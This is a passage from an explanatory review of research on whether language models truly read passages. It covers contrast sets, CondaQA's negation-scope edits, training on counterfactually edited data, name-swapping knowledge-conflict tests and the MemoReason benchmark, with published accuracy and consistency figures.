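A model that passes on the first sentence alone may be using either of the two skipping rules. Adding the harmless "almost" rules out one of them, and adding the missed match rules out the other. The last sentence doesn't contain "almost", so a model needs more than a rule about that word.

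Passing never proves comprehension, because someone can always think up another rule that fits all four sentences. But each control eliminates some rules, and those that remain must depend more closely on what the words mean. If a model passed hundreds of varied items of all four kinds without having trained on any of them, its success would be hard to explain without comprehension. The most useful controls are the ones that a known shortcut would fail. The test items also need to come from a different source than the training data, because a model can otherwise learn the habits of the person or program that made the edits.

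A wrong answer shows that the edit did not decide the model's output, but the model may still have registered it internally. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied models with downloadable weights that often answer questions involving negation wrongly. They found internal components that processed the negation correctly, while parts of the later layers promoted shortcut answers. Disabling those parts greatly improved accuracy.

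### Training on pairs edited by people

If a program edits text only by cancelling goals, a model trained on its edits can easily learn a shortcut. People make more varied edits, and research from 2019 onwards has examined whether training on those works better. Most of it is on two tasks simpler than reading comprehension. Sentiment analysis is judging whether a review is positive or negative. Natural language inference is judging whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

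For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. Researchers call the originals and edited copies together counterfactually augmented data. Any word the worker leaves alone appears once with each label, so it should stop being a clue. In ordinary reviews, for example, "horror" tends to go with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers had no reason to change either word, so neither predicted the label in the combined data.

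BERT trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews got 86% of edited reviews right. When half of the 3,400 were edited copies, it got 95% right, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by about two points. It also improved on text from other sources, from 80% to 85% on Amazon reviews and from 79% to 83% on Twitter posts.

In natural language inference, BERT correctly classified 45% of the pairs with an edited premise after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and 65% when the 8,300 pairs included edited ones. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs raised its accuracy only to 54%. The edits also weakened a well-known shortcut, guessing the answer from the hypothesis without reading the premise. A small network that saw only the hypothesis was right on 60% of ordinary test pairs after training on ordinary data, but on only 44% after training on the mixture of ordinary and edited pairs.

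The weakness in these results is that the same kind of worker, following the same instructions, edited both the training and the test items. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the edits leave recognisable traces. The gains on Amazon and Twitter can't come from these traces, but Kaushik and colleagues tested on other datasets only for sentiment.

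Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran this experiment on natural language inference, using a stronger model, RoBERTa, and test pairs from a wider range of texts. Training on 8,300 pairs, made up of originals and their edits, gave no advantage over training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. It hurt performance on one test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, adding a negation without changing what the hypothesis claims. Models trained on the edits handled this harmless negation worse than models trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than models trained on only the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited.

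Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that crowd workers often turn a supported hypothesis into a contradicted one by adding a negation, so the edited data links negation words to contradiction more strongly than the original data does. On pairs with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63% with ordinary training data to 56% with edited data.

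Their broader explanation is that an edit teaches a model more about the words it changes and less about the words it leaves alone. Suppose a worker changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". The verb decides the label, and "two" appears with both labels, as an irrelevant word would. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to ignore numbers, and then miss a change from "two" to "three". The same process that stops the model from using "horror" as a clue also makes it discard information that matters. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that training on edits is worse than not using them if the edits cover too little of the relevant information.

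They also sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. After training on pairs in which the worker had only inserted words, it got 79% of new insertions right, compared with 75% after ordinary training. On edits that added or removed a negation, it got 55% right, compared with 69% after ordinary training. The results were less consistent in yes/no reading comprehension. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on new negation edits from 63% to 73% and slightly lowered it on replaced words, but training on replaced words raised accuracy on every other type tested. With the total number of examples held constant, training on more types of edit made models better on unfamiliar text.

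Joshi and He also describe an extreme case in which every edit inserts a negation, and say that a model would then rely on negation words alone. The football reports come close to that case, and the results with the harmless "almost" matched their prediction.

For reading comprehension, the main argument for edited data has been that it is cheaper. In *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020), Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal had workers expand about 4,000 yes/no questions into 17,000 by changing a few words in each question but not the passage. They estimate that an edited question costs 20 cents and a new one 60. At those prices, one new question and three edited versions cost as much as two new questions, so the same budget buys twice as many questions. Training on the larger set improved accuracy by about ten points on questions edited by experts and five points on questions from another dataset.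 With equal numbers of questions, the edited ones had no clear advantage. Huang and colleagues point to evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one, and if so the saving disappears.

### Training for negation

Most recent work has looked for training data from other sources, as Schlegel and colleagues recommend. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) trained models on ordinary Wikipedia text, using two tasks that need no human labels. In the first, the model sees a sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. In the second, it judges whether one sentence follows another in the text. The false continuations are true ones with a negation added or removed.

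They tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about human-edited passages that involve negation. It is a harder test to pass by shortcut than the football reports, because some of its edits change the meaning and others only paraphrase. The accuracy of RoBERTa-base rose from 48% to 57%, and its consistency across all versions of a passage rose from 2% to 18%. The larger RoBERTa improved less, from 65% to 68% in accuracy and from 30% to 35% in consistency. These are modest scores next to a DICE of 92%, but they are better evidence, since the extra training used none of the benchmark's items. (The models did train on CondaQA's own training questions afterwards, as did the models in the comparison.)

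*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) extended the first task to 214 expressions of negation, including prefixes and suffixes, as in "uncomfortable" and "careless". The full dataset has 1.8 million examples, and the subset built on prefixes and suffixes helped most on CondaQA. It raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 54% to 68% and its consistency from 13% to 33%.

Most of that gain probably has little to do with negation. Rezaei and Blanco had measured 65% for RoBERTa-large without extra training, so the 54% looks like an unusually low starting point. As a control, Tan and Blanco continued training the models on sentences without negation, which alone brought RoBERTa-large to 64% but made the other three models worse. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024 that was tested without any training on CondaQA, the negation training raised accuracy only from 58.9% to 59.6%,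 which is not statistically significant.

Tan and Blanco's paper also gives a newer example of how easily models pass a benchmark after training on it. On NMoNLI, an inference test built around negation, RoBERTa-large got 6% right after training on ordinary inference data. When they trained such models on the training sets of NMoNLI and a similar benchmark, accuracy exceeded 99% on several test subsets. They judged those scores useless for comparing models and went back to ordinary training data.

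Another approach is to teach models which changes matter and which don't. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. For example, the hedged version of "I will go to school" was "I will probably go to school". They trained Llama 3 8B to classify the negated version as opposite in meaning to the original and the hedged version as not opposite. Its average score on four negation tests rose from 67% to 77%, but its accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 75% to 67%, mostly because of calculation errors.

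Including harmless changes should prevent a model from treating every added word as a reversal, but only if the changes really are harmless. The list of hedging words that Truong and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 includes "almost" and "nearly", so some of the training pairs may have taught the trained model that "almost" leaves a sentence's meaning more or less intact, which is the original mistake about Naomi Daniel.

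Larger and more recent models can learn shortcuts in the same way. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to answer questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" from memory, without a passage. Any city but Madrid is correct. Before training, the model changed its answer in 58% of the cases where it had answered the original question correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 97%, but the model then gave mostly one stock answer for each category. The most common answer in a category made up about 9% of its answers before training and 92% afterwards.

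A model that always answers "Paris" is right when asked what is not the capital of Spain, Italy or Japan, but wrong when asked what is not the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues checked cases like the last one, where the question rules out the model's default answer. In those cases, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34% to 19%. An alternative training objective, which applies a larger correction when the model is more confident of its original answer, raised the share only to 40%, though it also reached 97% overall and kept the answers varied.

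## Passages edited by people

Every edit in the football reports cancels a goal. People can change real passages in many more ways, but then both the correct answer and any claim that a model got it wrong depend on human judgement.

### Contrast sets

Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They advise a dataset's creators to change each of its test items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. They did this for ten datasets, five of which test reading comprehension.

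One of the five datasets, Quoref, is about what pronouns and similar phrases refer to. In one of its passages, the secret agent Matt Helm has to stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question is who is armed with spy gadgets, and the answer is Helm. The edit changes the phrase to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", which makes the answer Tung-Tze. In a passage from MC-TACO, a dataset about how long and how often things happen, the edit turns a "dissolute alcoholic" into a man with very healthy habits, so "every other night" is no longer a likely answer to how often he drinks.

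The "decision boundary" in the paper's title is the line between inputs with different correct answers. If every possible item is a point in a space, a model also divides that space into regions, one for each answer it gives. Ordinary test items are scattered thinly and share the habits of the people who wrote them, so a model can draw its lines in the wrong places and still have nearly every test item on the right side. A contrast set checks the area around a single item. For an item x, the local decision boundary is the set of nearby items with their correct answers,

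$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

and a contrast set is any sample from it. For the distance d between texts, Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge what counts as close.

DROP's crowd workers, for example, wrote many "How many" questions with the answer 2, and their questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the passage. The editors added a step to some questions, reversed others (for instance, by changing "shortest" to "longest") and rearranged events. In one passage, the Spanish regain Bahia and Breda in the spring of 1625 and repulse the English at Cadiz that autumn. The edited version moves the fighting at Cadiz to the previous winter, so the event mentioned last happened first. In a sample of 100 edited items, a strong model of the time had an F1 of 68% when the edit added a step, 53% when it reversed the question and 47% when it rearranged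 events.

The table gives the results for all five reading datasets, using some of the best models of 2019 and 2020.

| Dataset | What it tests | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Arithmetic, counting and ordering | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Quoref | What a phrase refers to | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new situation | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
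| BoolQ | Yes/no questions from web searches | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MC-TACO | Typical times and frequencies | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

(The scores on items are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and accuracy for BoolQ.)

The ROPES result is worse than the 15-point drop suggests. Each original item has one edited version. The model got both right in 17.6% of pairs, which is about 37% of the pairs whose original it got right. That is close to its 33% score on all edited items, so getting an original right barely predicted whether the model would get the edited version right.

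Some of these drops come from the edited items, not the models. Gardner and colleagues asked researchers who hadn't written the edits to answer at least 100 original items and their edited versions. The researchers' scores fell by 3 points on ROPES and 7 on Quoref, while the model's fell by 15 on each. Nearly half the model's drop on Quoref may therefore be due to edited items that were harder or less clear.

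Editing a passage does not by itself lower a model's score much. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with versions revised by Wikipedia editors and kept the questions whose answers still appeared in the new text. Sixteen models of roughly the same generation lost at most 1% of their F1 on the first version of SQuAD and 1.5% on the second.

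Three people edited the 947 DROP items in about 16 hours. Gardner and colleagues estimate that editing a thousand items usually takes one person about a week. They recommend against using crowd workers, who may not understand what the dataset is supposed to test, and against watching a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then target that model's quirks.

### CondaQA and the scope of a negation

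Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) applied the same approach to negation on a larger scale in *CONDAQA*. They used crowd workers, but only 36 who had passed a test, and gave them feedback over about seven months. The dataset has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages, with more than 200 expressions of negation. For each passage, a worker wrote three more versions: a paraphrase, one that changes the scope of the negation (the part of the sentence it applies to), and an affirmative one that undoes the negation.

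One passage is about a musician named Parsons, whose house burned down in 1973. The fire destroyed nearly everything he owned "with the exception of a guitar and a prized Jaguar automobile".

| Version | What the passage says | Could Parsons use his guitar after the fire? | Could he drive his Jaguar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nearly everything burned, with the exception of a guitar and a Jaguar | Yes | Yes |
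| Paraphrase | Nearly everything burned, and only a guitar and a Jaguar survived | Yes | Yes |
| Changed scope | Nearly everything burned, including a guitar, with the exception of a Jaguar | No | Yes |
| Affirmative | Nearly everything burned, including a guitar and a Jaguar | No | No |

(The table shortens the wording. The paraphrase, the affirmative version and the question about the car are illustrations and do not come from the dataset.)

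The edit to the scope keeps the phrase "with the exception of" but changes the passage so that the phrase no longer applies to the guitar. A model can't distinguish this version from the original just by detecting a negation. It has to work out which things survived. The football reports contain no comparable edits. Some edits in CondaQA add no words. One passage says that Sunni scholars trust certain narrators "whom Shia reject", and the worker swapped "Sunni" and "Shia".

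Unlike the football reports, CondaQA also has controls, which are questions whose correct answer should stay the same after an edit. Changing the scope of the negation changes the correct answer to 71% of the questions, and the affirmative version changes it for 78%. The remaining questions are controls, as are all the questions about paraphrases that workers wrote correctly.

For CondaQA, consistency (the share of questions answered correctly for all four versions of the passage) is much more informative than accuracy. Nearly all the answers (97%) are "yes", "no" or "don't know", so guessing is a bigger problem than in tests where the answer is a name. Always answering "no" gives 48% accuracy but only 1% consistency. A model trained on the questions and the negation expressions, without the passages, reached 57% accuracy and 15% consistency.

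The best model in 2022 was UnifiedQA-v2-3B, which Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned on CondaQA's training questions. It had an accuracy of 73% and a consistency of 42%, compared with 92% and 82% for people. On questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, the model was right 91% of the time when a change of scope left the answer the same and 63% of the time when it changed the answer. This is undersensitivity, but much milder than in the football experiment.

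### Newer models on groups of four

There seem to be no published CondaQA scores for any leading model of 2026. Tan and Blanco used CondaQA that year, but only on small models. Without fine-tuning on CondaQA, the best of these was a version of Llama 3.2 3B with extra training on negation, which had a consistency of only 15%.

The most useful recent figures are for two models from the winter of 2024–25, OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested both models without any CondaQA training, first with all four passages in one chat and then with a separate chat for each.

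| | People | o3-mini, one chat | o3-mini, separate chats | Llama 3.3, one chat | Llama 3.3, separate chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage right | 91.9% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| All four versions right | 81.6% | 45.9% | 40.3% | 48.5% | 36.2% |
| Original and paraphrase right | 93.6% | 69.6% | 67.3% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| Original and changed scope right | 86.5% | 55.5% | 51.5% | 62.8% | 51.0% |
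| Original and affirmative right | 88.2% | 56.9% | 48.5% | 67.3% | 54.1% |

(The figures for people come from the 2022 study, where the 91.9% covers edited passages as well as originals. The rows do not all use exactly the same questions, which is how a score for pairs can be higher than the score for originals.)

If o3-mini were 72.4% accurate on every version and its errors were independent, it would get all four versions right for 0.724⁴, or about 27%, of the questions. It actually did so for 46% in one chat, so its errors cluster, as errors tend to when some questions are hard in every version. A model that ignored the edits would instead fail at least one version of every question whose answer changes, which would spread its errors across many questions. The clustering therefore suggests that o3-mini responds to many of the edits.

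o3-mini's consistency is 46%. It would have been about 72% if the model had got every version right whenever it got the original right, so more than a third of the groups in which it answered the original correctly contain an error on another version. Most of the drop comes from edits that change the meaning. Requiring a correct answer on the paraphrase as well as the original lowers o3-mini's score by 3 points, while requiring one on the version with changed scope lowers it by 17.

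In a single chat, the model can compare later versions of the passage with earlier ones. This helped Llama, whose score on changed scope fell from 63% to 51% in separate chats, while its score on paraphrases hardly moved. Separate chats are the better test of reading, because people who give a model a contract or a medical report don't usually include a second copy with one clause changed.

Llama's consistency in separate chats was 36%, almost exactly the 37% (0.778⁴) that independent errors would give. Its errors probably weren't independent, though. Hard questions raise consistency above that level and missed edits lower it, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

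The scope of a negation appears to be difficult for models even when they only have to identify it. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that language models given worked examples can identify negation words and their scope to some extent, but not reliably.

On the DROP contrast sets, o3-mini had an F1 of 84% on the originals and a consistency of 54%. Llama had 71% and 36%. The model from the 2020 experiment had 80% and 39%, but it had been trained on DROP's own questions. Models have improved modestly on this test, at least up to early 2025.

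### Edits written by a language model

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues doubted that automatic methods could make edits that change the answer, because this usually requires a model that can already do the task. By 2024 the approach was worth trying, and Gill and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a language model could write a dataset like CondaQA.

Gill and colleagues used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It did badly with the instructions written for crowd workers, and none of its first 16 scope edits was valid. After ten rounds of revision, they had a procedure in several steps:

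1. The model identifies what the sentence negates.
2. It writes a question to which that thing is the answer.
3. It edits the sentence so that the answer changes but the negation expression stays.
4. It rewrites the rest of the passage to fit.
5. Further calls to the model discard edits that seem incoherent or seem not to have changed the scope.

With this procedure, one of the researchers judged 89% of 114 scope edits valid. The figure was at least 96% for paraphrases and affirmative versions, and 73% for questions. "Valid" here means that an edit follows the guidelines for its kind, not that anyone has checked the answer.

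Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers to compare human and model edits of 31 CondaQA passages. The researchers slightly preferred the model's edits. They chose its paraphrase ten times and the human one six times, and were almost evenly split on changes of scope. The remaining comparisons were ties. Gill and colleagues think the researchers preferred the model's edits because they are simpler and follow the guidelines more closely, whereas people interpret the guidelines freely and add touches of their own.

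The model-written items were mostly easier, however. The table gives the CondaQA results for five models with all four passages in one chat.

| Model | Original passages, human-written set | All four versions, human-written set | Original passages, model-written set | All four versions, model-written set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 39.5% | 79.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 37.2% | 84.1% | 47.7% |
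| o3-mini | 72.4% | 41.9% | 83.1% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 51.2% | 81.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% | 39.5% | 76.3% | 38.6% |

(The "original passages" come from Wikipedia in both sets, but the questions about them differ.)

Llama had the highest consistency on the human-written set and the lowest on the model-written one. Gill and colleagues conclude that a model-written test can't replace a human-written one even for ranking models. They may be right, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the model-written questions were easier. The sets are tiny, and Llama's drop from 22 of 43 groups to 16 of 44 could easily be chance. When the questions were asked in separate chats, Llama's consistency was 28% on the human-written set and 27% on the model-written one. In that version of the test, only GPT-4 Turbo, which had written the model-written set, and GPT-4o,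 from the same family, had clearly higher consistency on that set.

On DROP, the difference in difficulty looks much larger. All five models scored 17 to 24 F1 points higher on the model-written questions, and their ranking stayed broadly the same. But the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 62% on it, compared with 83% on a larger sample of 1,000 human-written DROP questions and 85% on the model-written ones. Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from which human-written questions were sampled.

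Human-written CondaQA questions average 27 words, and model-written ones average 18. One example suggests that the human-written questions also require more inference. A passage describes the volcano Pinatubo as inconspicuous and little known before it erupted in 1991. The human-written question asks whether one could assume that it was fairly low or lacked the usual cone shape, so the reader must work out what "inconspicuous" implies about a mountain. GPT-4 Turbo's question asks whether Pinatubo would have been a main attraction on a geological tour before the eruption, which is close to what the passage states.

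*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), which studied systems that look up documents before answering, found that synthetic questions were more specific and technical in three of its four datasets, while people's were often vague. Not all studies find that rankings change. According to *SHELF* (2026), Majurski and Matuszek showed that model-written tests based on real documents can reproduce the rankings from human-curated ones.

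The filtering step is the biggest worry for anyone hoping to build tests of meaning-changing edits cheaply. It keeps an edit only if a language model can tell that the meaning changed, so it tends to throw out the subtle edits that models miss, which are the ones most needed in the test. Gill and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that their procedure increased validity but reduced difficulty. A stronger model than GPT-4 Turbo would probably write better edits, but the same problem would arise if that model also did the filtering and the test was for models at its level.

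Checking a sample by hand wouldn't reveal this, because the surviving edits look fine. Using models also saves less money than it seems to. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but models couldn't reliably answer their own questions, so Gill and colleagues paid people $1,744 for 1,242 answers. They suggest using model-written items for large numbers of simple checks and leaving the difficult cases to people.

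### How much bad labels can explain

The researchers who compared the edits also judged whether each one was valid. Of those made by people, they accepted only 65% of the paraphrases, 61% of the changes of scope and 58% of the questions, but 90% of the affirmative versions. With only 31 of each, the margin of error on the lower figures is about plus or minus 17 points. If two in five scope edits are faulty, the models' poor scores may be due to flaws in the test.

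An invalid edit can still have a correct answer in the key. For example, the guidelines say a paraphrase must not contain the original negation expression, so one that keeps it is invalid even if its meaning is right. The researchers also seem to have been strict. They accepted 65% to 84% of the model's edits, while one of the study's authors had accepted 87% to 94% of the same edits.

Five people answered every CondaQA test question, and Ravichander and colleagues generally kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed, which removed 1,160 items. This filtering makes the answer key more reliable, but it also inflates the human score. The researchers marked each person's answer against the most common answer among the other four, so people automatically score 80% or 100% on any question where at least four agree. The human accuracy of 92% is therefore partly a result of this filtering,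 and people would do worse on an unfiltered set.

Still, errors in the answer key can't easily explain the whole gap in consistency between people (82%) and o3-mini (46%). Even if the key had a wrong answer in every group that people failed, and o3-mini failed all of those groups too, leaving them out would raise o3-mini's consistency only to 46/82, or 56%.

Mistakes that nearly everyone makes would matter more, since they raise people's scores and lower the score of a model that reads carefully. To explain the full gap, more than a third of the groups would need to contain such a mistake, or roughly one answer in ten. That would be a high rate for questions on which at least four out of five people agreed, but it isn't impossible.

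The pattern of errors is better evidence. If the answer key were the main problem, people and models should find the same kinds of edit difficult to a similar degree. People score 7 points lower on edits that change scope than on paraphrases. In separate chats, o3-mini scores 16 points lower and Llama 27. Some of the difficulty is in the items, since people also find them harder, but subtracting the human drop still leaves at least half of o3-mini's drop and about three quarters of Llama's.

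Faulty questions and labels in other datasets have made models look less accurate than they are. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to leading models of January 2025 and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found problems with up to 30% of the questions in their samples from SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

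Some of the faults came from careless meaning-changing edits. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that workers altered so that the passage no longer answers them. One worker changed "is" to "isn't", producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Most of the faults in the reading datasets, though, were open-ended questions with acceptable answers missing from the key. Such omissions are much less likely with CondaQA's yes/no questions.

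Models still made genuine errors after Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the faulty items. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Nobody seems to have checked CondaQA in the same way, by rereading the passages where strong models' answers differ from the answer key. Until someone does, its scores are good evidence that models of early 2025 missed changes of scope more often than people did, but they only roughly measure the size of the gap.

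## Familiar passages with changed names, numbers and facts

The players in the football reports are fictional, so a model knows only what it reads about them in the passage. Most real passages are about people, companies and wars that also appear in a model's training data, often many times. A model can therefore miss an edit in a second way, by answering from parametric memory (the information it stored during training) instead of from the passage.

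A model can make this kind of error even if it understood the changed words, because it may have given more weight to what it had stored. Outside a test, that can be sensible, since someone who reads that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 ought to suspect a mistake. It counts as an error here because the task is to answer from the passage.

### Swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, devised a method that many later tests copy. When the answer to a question is a name, date or number, their program replaces every mention of it in the passage, usually with another item of the same type. In their example, the question is who the US fought in the First World War. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, but the model still answers "Germany".

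They score a model on the questions that it answered correctly before the swap. If p_o is the share for which it repeats the original answer and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio leaves out the many answers that matched neither the original passage nor the edited one. A low ratio is also ambiguous because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have known the original answer.

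Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of several sizes on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. When the original answer also occurred in the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. Larger models did better in the football experiment but worse here, probably because they remember more. When the original answer did not occur in the training questions, the ratio was much lower, at 1.5% in one comparison. Much of what these models recalled therefore probably came from fine-tuning, not from general knowledge about the world.

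Training also affected how much the models relied on the passages. Those trained on less relevant passages answered from memory more often, presumably because they had learned that the passage might not contain the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a trivia dataset for a model trained with several passages per question. Adding swapped passages to the training data also lowered the ratio, from 27% to 2% in one of Longpre and colleagues' comparisons.

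Swapping a single name can leave a passage that makes little sense. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, used this method to produce 99,094 items. In one, the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois", and the passage later mentions the Amritsar White Sox. A model that answers "Chicago" may be correcting an obvious mistake. In another printed example, the expected answer is Sri Lanka although the passage still names the Maldives, so a careful reader would be marked wrong. All 200 items in the quality audit passed, but the automatic audit checked things like whether the new name was present, not whether the text was plausible.

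Models seem more likely to follow a passage when it is more fluent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts Longpre and colleagues' results with a 2024 study in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the text. The two studies also used different models, so text quality is only a partial explanation.

Small open models still often fail the swap test. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gave the substituted answer 67% to 75% of the time. They then changed how the models pick each word by comparing predictions made with and without the passage and boosting whatever the passage made more likely, most strongly where the two predictions conflicted. This raised the rate for the three older models to between 82% and 88% without further training.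 The passage must therefore have already influenced the models' predictions in many cases where they failed to give the swapped name. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that whether a model uses the passage or its memory corresponds to a single direction in its internal state, and that pushing the state along that direction changes which of the two it uses.

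Models can also follow a passage when they shouldn't. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that a conflict between passage and memory has little effect on tasks that need little stored knowledge, but greatly lowers performance on tasks that depend on it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites their finding that a plausible false passage cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89% to 34% on questions that call for stored knowledge.

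### The same questions about real and invented facts

Changing one name in a famous story tests whether a model relies on the text or on its memory. It doesn't show whether the model reads equally well when it knows nothing about the subject. To test that, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) replaces every name, date and number in a passage.

They started from 100 excerpts, nearly all from the introductions of Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. Each has twelve questions, combining four question types with three answer types. Extractive questions ask for something the passage states outright. The other three types require arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or some other inference. The answer either changes when the facts change, stays the same, or is missing from the passage, in which case the model should reply that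 it can't be determined.

Next, they turned each passage into a template and filled it in ten times with invented facts, which gives 12,000 invented items to set against the 1,200 real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 made up the names, and the researchers checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure that nobody and nothing already had them. A solver chose the numbers and dates. Every version has to obey rules written for that passage, for example:

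- If nine injured and five dead make fourteen casualties, the new numbers must add up too.
- Events must stay in the same order.
- An invented place and the adjective for its people must match.
- Numbers must stay in a sensible range, so that nobody lives to 800.

Claude Opus 4.6 also drafted the templates, rules and questions. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours checking them and had to correct almost half of the questions and answers.

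One of the invented passages is recognisably an altered version of the article on France. In it, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and its current political system begins in 1949. The real dates are 1944 and 1958. The question is how many years passed between the two events, so the correct answer changes from 14 to 11, but one small model answered 9.

MemoReason's main advance over earlier work is that it compares each real question with ten invented versions that keep the same sentences and reasoning steps. Models also did worse on invented facts in CofCA, a 2024 benchmark, but its real and invented passages came with different questions. As Tighidet and colleagues point out, the invented set may simply have been harder. Pairing the questions also lets researchers check whether a wrong answer about Velanthor is the right answer about France.

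### What the nine models did

The models were told to use only the document. The table gives accuracy on all questions, then the change in accuracy on reasoning questions whose correct answer differs between the real and invented versions.

| Model | Real passages | Invented passages | Change on reasoning questions with a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | −7.8 points |
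| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | −6.6 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | −6.5 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | −6.5 points |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | −8.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | −6.6 points |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | −7.8 points |

All nine models did worse on the reasoning questions with a new answer, and every drop is statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell less because for two thirds of the questions the answer stays the same or is missing from the passage. The strongest of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

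The change looks more serious when expressed as error rates. Going by the published error counts, Claude missed about 3% of the reasoning questions with a new answer on the real passages and 11% on the invented ones. Scores fell most on inference questions, by 7 to 16 points depending on the model.

More reasoning did not remove the gap between real and invented passages. With GPT-OSS 20B, Tighidet and colleagues found a gap in overall accuracy of 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high. They also compared the two OLMo models, only one of which reasons step by step before answering. On the reasoning questions, that model scored 15.0 points higher than the other on real passages and 12.6 points higher on invented ones, so reasoning helped with both but widened the gap.

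They also tested seven of the models on passages with only some of the names and numbers replaced. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half. For six of the seven models, it was lowest when 50% to 80% of the items were invented, and 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when all of them were invented. Claude's lowest score was 91.88%, at 80%. A partly changed passage puts real names next to false facts, so a model's stored knowledge can conflict with the text, whereas a fully invented passage gives it little to recall. That would explain the recovery, but a change of less than a point could also be chance.

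### Whether the models recalled the real answers

If the models had recalled a stored answer instead of reasoning, their wrong answers about Velanthor would be correct for France. Tighidet and colleagues found that this was the case for 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, depending on the model. In the football experiment, by comparison, 82% of the errors repeated the old answer.

The real share is probably somewhat higher. An appendix describes the rate as an average over questions, with a question the model never got wrong counted as zero. That description is for a follow-up test, but the main figures also fit it. For example, Claude's rate on extractive questions is 1.0%, which can't be a simple share of its 41 wrong answers.

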